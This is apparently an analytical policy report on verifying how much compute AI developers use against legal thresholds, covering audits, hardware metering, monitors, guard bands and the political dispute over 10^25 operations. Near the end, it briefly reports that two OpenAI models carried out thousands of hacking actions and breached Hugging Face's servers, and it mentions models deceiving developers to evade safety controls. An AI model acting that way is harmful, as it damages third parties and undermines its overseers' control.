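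A customer can also split its training between providers. If it rents 10,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for two weeks each, and runs them at 40% utilisation, each provider supplies about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half the European threshold of 10^25, but the total is 1.4 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of use as well as the total. At this rate the customer would pass the threshold in about 29 days, which would give each provider a reason to ask questions despite its own low total.

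#### Confidentiality and independence

Heim and colleagues argue that compute accounting needs only information about how the hardware is used, most of which cloud providers already collect for billing and maintenance. To address customers' possible concern that providers would be spying on them for the government, they reject giving providers access to customers' code and data. If a regulator needs more detail, customers may eventually be able to use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip, to prove a fact about their work without revealing the rest, but this is not yet proven in production.

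The reply is convincing for code and data, but less so for the compute total, which most large developers keep secret. A provider could send the total to the regulator without publishing it. Restricting the scheme to the few customers with enough chips for a very large run would also protect the privacy of all other customers.

Cloud records are less independent when the provider and the developer belong to the same company or work closely together. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own chips, but an internal record is closer to self-reporting than a bill from a separate business. Jurisdiction is another obstacle for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance. This would help verify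 the accounts a developer names, but a developer wouldn't ask for the records of an account it had forgotten.

### Accounting for every chip

An inspector can look for work missing from a developer's report by starting with the hardware. The inspector counts the chips, calculates the most computation they could have done, and subtracts every use that the developer has declared and someone has verified. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that a data centre operator would try to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

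*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies this to a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above a threshold. The developer would provide a verified record of every workload in its data centres, and show that none contributed to such a training run and that together they used the data centres' full capacity.

A dishonest developer can hide training from an ordinary report by leaving it out. But if it has to account for every chip-hour, it must attribute the hidden training to something else, for example by exaggerating how much compute it used to serve customers. The inspector therefore has to check the permitted uses as carefully as the training.

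How complete the accounting has to be depends on the size of the data centre. Let *C* be the most compute the chips could have performed and *v* the share that the inspector has verified as something other than omitted training on this model. With *K* for the threshold and *R* for the verified figure for the model, the accounts rule out a crossing if:

(1 − v) × C < K − R

The hypothetical developer is 2.0 × 10^24 operations below the European threshold. If its chips could have performed 4.0 × 10^25 operations, the inspector would have to verify the use of more than 95% of that capacity. Meta once announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If a company with that many ran them all for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 4.4 × 10^27 operations, and the inspector would have to verify more than 99.95%. Failing to verify that much wouldn't prove an undercount, since the chips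 might have been doing other work during the unexplained hours. The method is much better at ruling out a large secret run than at settling a close case at a large company.

#### Declared and performed operations

If a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations and outside measurements show that its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, the difference may come from recomputing activations rather than from hidden work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that recomputation makes it harder to check declared work with outside sensors.

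Full recomputation adds a third, which would explain 1.33 × 10^25 of the measured operations. The remaining 1.7 × 10^24 would need another explanation, such as steps the developer repeated after interruptions. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could use such a gap to conceal prohibited work.

The same gap could make an honest developer appear to have undercounted. If the invented developer had accurately reported 8.0 × 10^24 operations and had recomputed every forward pass, its chips would have performed about 1.07 × 10^25. An inspector who compared that total with the European threshold without subtracting the recomputation would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed it.

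#### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can check that a declared training run took place as described by repeating small parts of it. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes saved copies of the model's weights, the training data, the settings and the random seed. The inspector repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks whether the result matches the second copy.

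A small sample can be enough. Suppose the developer divides its run into 10,000 equal segments and has falsified 5% of them. If the inspector chooses 59 segments at random, the chance of including at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

Repeating those 59 segments takes about 0.6% of the original compute, assuming that a false segment never passes the test. Re-running can confirm the size of the model, the amount of data and the operations behind them, so it is a strong check on how declared work was measured. It can't directly detect a run that has no transcript, but it can help show that other work accounts for all the chips, which would leave none for such a run.

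Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could start keeping transcripts within a year. They rate the feasibility of partial re-running as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. The main objection to re-running is that the inspector needs the code and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the segment in a data centre that both sides trust and disclosing only whether it matched. They admit that making the data centre secure enough could require new hardware or very strict precautions.

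Their study concerns treaties between countries that might spend heavily on cheating. A regulator checking companies under its own jurisdiction has an easier task, and Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector who reads the code at the developer's site needs no new hardware, though the company has to trust the inspector.

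### Recording operations in the hardware

A meter built into each chip could record operations as they happen, including on chips a developer owns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips produce signed measurements of training activity, which a developer could submit when its training compute exceeds a legal reporting threshold. The signature would let a regulator detect later changes to the measurements.

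Ansari compares three designs for metering compute:

- Thousands of small security circuits could sit across the chip, each deducting from a permitted allowance of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would be physically exposed.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but a single failure could defeat it, and its effect on speed is unknown.
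- Developers could use the performance counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against cheating because engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them.

Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. He cites an estimate that development will take 18 months to four years, and that it will take another four years for enough chips to have it. If manufacturers had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, existing counters could help a regulator deal with cooperative companies.

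Even a perfect meter would not produce the legal total, because it would count recomputation and safety tests, which the European rule excludes, and would not show which of the developer's models each operation belonged to. Someone would have to combine its readings with a log of the workloads. Metering poses less of a confidentiality problem than re-running, because a meter can report a number without revealing code or weights. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

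#### Sensors outside the chip

An outside sensor avoids some of the delay because it doesn't require a new chip. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU while it was idle, training a model or generating answers. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the data from idling and generating answers, which counted as permitted work, so that anything unusual would raise an alarm. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

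The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine the signals before they could act on them.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly runs training while the inspector makes that recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any other alarm. The inspector would have to supervise this stage, and perhaps see the code. Kimpson's monitor also identifies the type of work but doesn't count operations. It could expose a false claim that a cluster was only serving customers, but it couldn't show whether a declared run took 8.0 × 10^24 operations or 10^25.

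Cryptography offers stronger proof but requires much more computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The system needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, so proving one reply in a hundred would take about 72% as much GPU time as producing all of them. FlashProve covers a model's replies, not its training, so it could support an account of how compute was used only by confirming some of the non-training work.

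In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concluded in December that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. That judgement concerns treaties, for which the tools must resist a hostile state. Billing records and comparisons between estimates are already usable but provide much weaker evidence.

### Searching for undeclared training

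The methods above usually start from a known developer, data centre or customer. To find unknown ones, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require cloud providers to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters from company announcements, mandatory reports and chip sales. Because satellite images and other surveillance are intrusive, Erben and colleagues regard them as a last resort.

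These checks show who could have trained a large model, but not whether they did. A company with 350,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours at 40% utilisation. A regulator could use the map to decide which companies to question, but not to estimate the compute used to train a particular model. The map is more informative when a company claims to have few chips but owns a large cluster.

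Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from a model's benchmark scores, which could expose an undeclared model once it is on the market. But Epoch AI's estimates of this kind have large errors, so the method can identify little beyond gross discrepancies.

The United States has adopted customer checks to enforce export controls rather than to verify reported compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 that requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule treats a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation.

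This export control does not require anyone to report a model's training compute. But 760 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. A government has therefore already chosen to ask about customers at roughly that scale, though only for some data centres and customers.

### Compute allocation disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between activities and let an outside auditor verify the result. It presents this as a first step towards slowing the development of more capable AI. A company that agreed to limit its research could use the disclosures to show that it had kept to the limit.

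Lifland says auditors would have two tasks: verifying that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and verifying that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. These tasks closely match the two problems with compute totals, since auditors could account accurately for the visible chips and still miss hidden ones.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the scheme would work:

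1. The company logs the GPU-hours of every workload, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the time. For research and development, the log also includes the code and datasets.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100. People and AI systems then classify the work by whether it helps to make models more capable, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
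3. It publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for research and development that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers, 7% sits idle, and smaller categories make up the rest. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability for false statements.

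#### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. They predicted this figure for a proposed scheme rather than measuring it by testing auditors' findings against a known total.

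The 6% figure and the Commission's 30% margin measure different things. The Commission's margin applies to one model's cumulative operations, while the disclosures give shares of a company's GPU-hours over a short period, across all its models and experiments.

A company running 350,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in two weeks. If the 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, it amounts to 10^25 operations, enough to train a model up to the European threshold. If the error is instead 6% of the hours behind the invented model, the model's true total would be at most about 8.5 × 10^24, and the developer could be confident that it was below the threshold.

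Someone would also have to convert the GPU-hours into operations and separate final training runs from experiments. The European rule excludes experiments, but they fall into the same category as final training runs, capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's design, the log entries for research don't have to name the model the work contributed to. If they did, and if the logs also recorded utilisation for each job, an auditor could use them to add up one model's total compute over several disclosure periods.

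The detailed logs would contain trade secrets and sometimes records of customers' use. The proposal limits publication to broad shares and a sample of project descriptions, while the auditor checks the underlying records. This protects the company better than publishing the logs would, but the public has to rely on the auditor's competence and independence.

### Checks available in practice

The Commission's power to request information clearly covers compute, and Erben and colleagues expect that it can also request the inputs to each estimate. The Commission could already use this power to compare a developer's hardware and architecture figures. Because the developer supplies the answers, the power is better suited to finding a mistake in a declared run than to finding an undeclared one.

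US states are beginning to legislate on outside audits of AI companies. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern AI auditing, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit requirement helps with compute thresholds only if the auditor has to check the compute total and the list of activities counted in it. Otherwise, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its published safety procedures without checking how many operations went into any model.

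Companies can also give outside evaluators access. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to host embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests advanced AI models. The evaluators would have continuing, employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. METR conducted a review at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and its account of the review contains redactions.

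An evaluator with access to training systems could compare a reported compute total with the original logs and ask engineers about accounts or training stages missing from the total. But Holland & Knight describe the proposal as concerning the safety of AI development and don't mention verifying compute totals. To help apply a threshold, an evaluator would need explicit instructions to check the total and permission to publish at least whether it was correct.

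## How rules can allow for an uncertain count

Even a good audit usually leaves a range of possible totals, but a regulator has to decide whether a model is above or below the threshold. Close to 10^25 operations, an official can miss a model that has crossed the threshold or impose duties on a developer whose model has not. Unless measurement improves, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which is worse.

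### Guard bands

Inspectors routinely compare imperfect measurements with legal limits, and metrology, the study of measurement, has a standard way to do this. *JCGM 106:2012*, a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value at which the inspector acts. The gap between them is called a guard band. The European rule has no guard band, because providers compare their best estimate with 10^25 and the 30% margin doesn't change that threshold.

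Suppose that the invented developer's figure of 8.0 × 10^24 contains only random error, with a log standard deviation of 0.15, and that nobody has a prior reason to favour one true total over another. The chance that the true total exceeds the threshold is then:

P(T > K) = 1 − Φ((ln K − ln R) / σ) = 1 − Φ(0.223 / 0.15) ≈ 7%

To keep this chance below 5%, the reported figure has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the threshold:

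R = 10^25 × e^(−1.645 × 0.15) ≈ 7.81 × 10^24

Under this rule, a developer has to act as if its model has crossed the threshold once its figure reaches about 7.8 × 10^24. The invented developer would already have to act, although its best estimate is 20% below the threshold. Prior information makes little difference in this example. Someone who expected a total of 10^25 from the developer's chips, with a log standard deviation of 0.4, would put the chance of a crossing at 8% and the figure that triggers action at 7.7 × 10^24.

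The guard band's drawback is that more developers take on duties they don't owe:

| True total | Possible mistake | Chance if developers act at 10^25 | Chance if they act at 7.81 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10^24 | Unneeded duties | 0.2% | 11% |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | Unneeded duties | 24% | 83% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | Missed crossing | 26% | 1% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | Missed crossing | 11% | 0.2% |

Whether a guard band is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. Acting at a 5% chance of a crossing makes sense if missing one is 19 times as bad as imposing unneeded duties. If it is four times as bad, developers should act at a 20% chance, which corresponds to a figure of about 8.8 × 10^24. If the two mistakes are equally bad, there should be no guard band.

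A guard band can also protect the person under inspection. In an example from JCGM 106, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. A regulator that wanted to be 95% sure that a developer had crossed the threshold before fining it would need a figure of about 1.28 × 10^25. It could combine the two approaches by asking for records or an audit from 7.8 × 10^24 and reserving fines for figures above 1.28 × 10^25. An unnecessary request for records burdens a developer much less than the full set of duties.

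### Why a guard band doesn't protect against omissions

The width of a guard band depends on how much random errors vary. If a developer's records leave out part of the work, its figures vary around a value that is already too low, and the guard band is too narrow. The table shows what happens to a model whose true total is exactly 10^25:

| Omitted share | Chance that the report is below 7.81 × 10^24 | Limit needed to keep the chance at 5% |
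|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 17% | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 44% | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 77% | 5.5 × 10^24 |

More precise measurement can make a missed crossing more likely. If the developer averages two independent estimates, the log standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.106, and the limit rises to 8.4 × 10^24. This adjustment is right if the records are complete. But if both estimates omit the same 20%, the chance of missing the crossing rises from 44% to 68%, because the reports cluster more tightly around a value that is too low.

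A regulator could widen the guard band to allow for omissions if it knew how large they were. In the invented audit sample of five models, reports were typically 80% of the true total, with a log standard deviation of 0.20. Those figures would put the limit at about 5.8 × 10^24, though five audits are too few to rely on. A wider band also penalises developers that keep complete records, since one that correctly reports 6.0 × 10^24 would have to act because of other companies' omissions. The regulator could avoid this by applying a narrower band to any developer whose list of training activities has passed an audit.

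### Rules that need a less exact count

Other designs rely less on the reported figure. To compare them, suppose a company earns $2 billion a year from AI. Its model took 1.02 × 10^25 operations, but the company reports 7.5 × 10^24 because it forgot to count its synthetic data.

| Rule | Does the rule cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Reported figure above 10^25 | No |
| Guard band, or upper end of the estimate above 10^25 | No, because 7.5 × 10^24 is below the limit of 7.81 × 10^24 |
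| High default values for missing records | Yes, if the reporting form asks about synthetic data |
| Threshold lowered to 5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25 *and* revenue above $500 million | No |
| Compute above 10^25 *or* revenue above $500 million | Yes |
| Capability tests | Yes, if the model reaches the required score |
| Designation by the regulator | Yes, if the regulator learns enough about the model |

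#### Ranges and default values

Requiring developers to act when the upper end of their estimate reaches the threshold has the same effect as a guard band, except that each developer's own uncertainty sets the width. A company with good records can act later than one with poor records. But developers also have a reason to claim more precision than they have. The invented developer could move its limit to 8.5 × 10^24, and avoid acting on a figure of 8.0 × 10^24, by stating a log standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.15.

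The regulator therefore needs to see how the developer arrived at its range. The European Commission already asks providers to document their uncertainties, but a wide range has no consequence if the best estimate is below 10^25. A stricter rule could make developers report a figure for every type of training activity and use a high default value wherever they lack records. A missing record would then raise the total instead of counting as zero. This works only for activities the rule lists, and developers would still leave out any cloud account they don't know about.

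Obligations on compute providers, such as cloud companies, could create a record of training compute separate from developers' own reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have imposed obligations on compute providers.

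#### A lower threshold

Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 creates a wide guard band for the largest models. A developer whose model took 10^26 operations would have to omit more than 90% of them to fall below the new threshold. This margin doesn't depend on an estimate of the measurement error.

But errors would then matter for models near 10^25, which are more numerous. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. Legislators who chose 10^25 because they considered models of that size dangerous would still need a guard band below it.

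#### Revenue

Company revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already audit it. SB 53 uses both. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, but every frontier developer must report safety incidents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

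A revenue test reduces the burden on small companies, but it doesn't help with undercounting if a developer must also exceed the compute threshold. An undercount of compute can then exempt even the richest company. A rule that applied to companies above *either* threshold would avoid this, but it would also cover large companies whose models pose little risk.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, relies more heavily on company size. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Financial thresholds also have problems, as the cluster of Spanish firms reporting just under €6 million in revenue shows, and they would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

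#### Capabilities and designation

Testing what a model can do doesn't require counting operations. An expert group that Governor Newsom commissioned recommended moving toward such tests in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the group wanted regulators to consider benchmark performance, the number of commercial users and the level of risk as well as compute, and to update the thresholds as technology changes.

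The group objects that a fixed compute threshold causes both kinds of mistake even when the count is exact. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy* illustrates this with a small model that helps people design malware, which should attract scrutiny, and a larger one that companies use only for business analytics, which might not need it. A guard band can't correct this, because compute is only a rough guide to risk.

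Capability tests have two disadvantages compared with compute. A developer can't run them until the model exists, and they can be secret. Under the Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", the director of the National Security Agency designates those models through a benchmarking process that may be classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, so most companies can't see which models it covers. A developer can at least compare its own records with a published compute threshold.

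The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold but also lets the Commission designate models below it, using criteria in an annex that include benchmark results and the number of users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model. This power limits the damage from an undercount, because a model that is clearly among the most capable will attract attention whatever its developer reports. It is less useful for models that companies use only internally, because outsiders can't test them.

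### The dispute over 10^25

Threshold design became a political dispute in the United States in late 2026. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal rules cover developers of models that require more than 10^25 operations to train, if those developers also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research and development spending above $1 billion. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

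Anthropic's proposal would do little about undercounting. It doesn't define which activities count as training, so the disagreements over synthetic data and inherited weights would continue at a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26. Independent evaluators would review each developer's risk assessment, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to check the compute total. They also could not publish confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

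Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters in October that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is private, so it is unclear whether it keeps the 10^25 figure.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November. He said it was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that it would favour established companies, because rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

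This is a fair objection to a rule based on compute alone, but Anthropic's framework also has a financial test. A developer that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research would be exempt no matter how much compute it used. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also describes the framework as applying only to the largest developers. Sacks could reply that Congress might drop the financial test, or that the agency might later relax it. Zvi reports a similar worry from a critic of the FRONTIER Act, who accepted that the bill wouldn't end open-source AI but feared that the regulator could move its thresholds.

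The figure of 10^27 FLOP is also doubtful. As of September, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic's unverified statement is correct, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which would be less than ten times 10^25.

### California's November report

Newsom released another set of recommendations in November 2026, in a report called "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations aren't law, and legislators don't return to Sacramento until 7 December.

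The main recommendations concern oversight of AI companies, not the definition of a frontier model. The state would set minimum safety standards, license independent evaluators and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters lists further proposals, including cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither CalMatters nor Random Lengths News, which also covered the announcement, mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold.

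#### Compute for AI research

According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the agency proposes a new use for compute figures. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling their work.

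If a company omits 20% of its AI research compute and 20% of everything else, the total it reports is too low, but the share it reports for AI research is still correct. If it uses 25% of its compute for AI research and classifies a fifth of that as something else, it reports a share of 20%. Classification errors would therefore matter more for the cap on that share than missing records spread evenly across the company's work.

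#### The Hugging Face attack

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed the company's compute figures, made a stronger claim about the threshold. According to IT之家, he said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a report that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July 2026 and got inside the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

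McCandlish's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published compute totals that would confirm it. If both models used less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 did not cover them. If either used more, the attack might still have fallen outside the law's reporting duty because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. According to the National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, so whether the attack had to be reported would depend on its details.

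A lower threshold would help only if the models' compute was the reason. The November report addresses the possibility that it wasn't, because according to Wiblin, companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one.

#### A high threshold or a low count

McCandlish claims that the threshold is too high, not that developers undercount. The two problems have different remedies. Suppose one model took 6 × 10^25 operations and its developer reported exactly that. Another took 1.1 × 10^26, but its developer omitted 20% and reported 8.8 × 10^25. Both appear to be below California's threshold. An audit would bring the second model within the law but confirm that the first is exempt. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover both, so the two arguments are easy to confuse.

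The same evidence can't fully support both changing the threshold and checking companies' figures. If Anthropic's figures are accurate, they are a good reason to lower the threshold or add a capability test. If Anthropic undercounted and its most capable models really used more than 10^26 operations, the existing threshold already covers them, and California's problem is that it doesn't check the figures.

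Any change to the threshold would take time. California's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations that take account of international standards (California Governor's Office, 2025), so it could propose matching Europe's 10^25. But Wiblin points out that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, and making it effective immediately requires a two-thirds majority in both houses. If the training compute of the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be nearly six times higher by January 2028.
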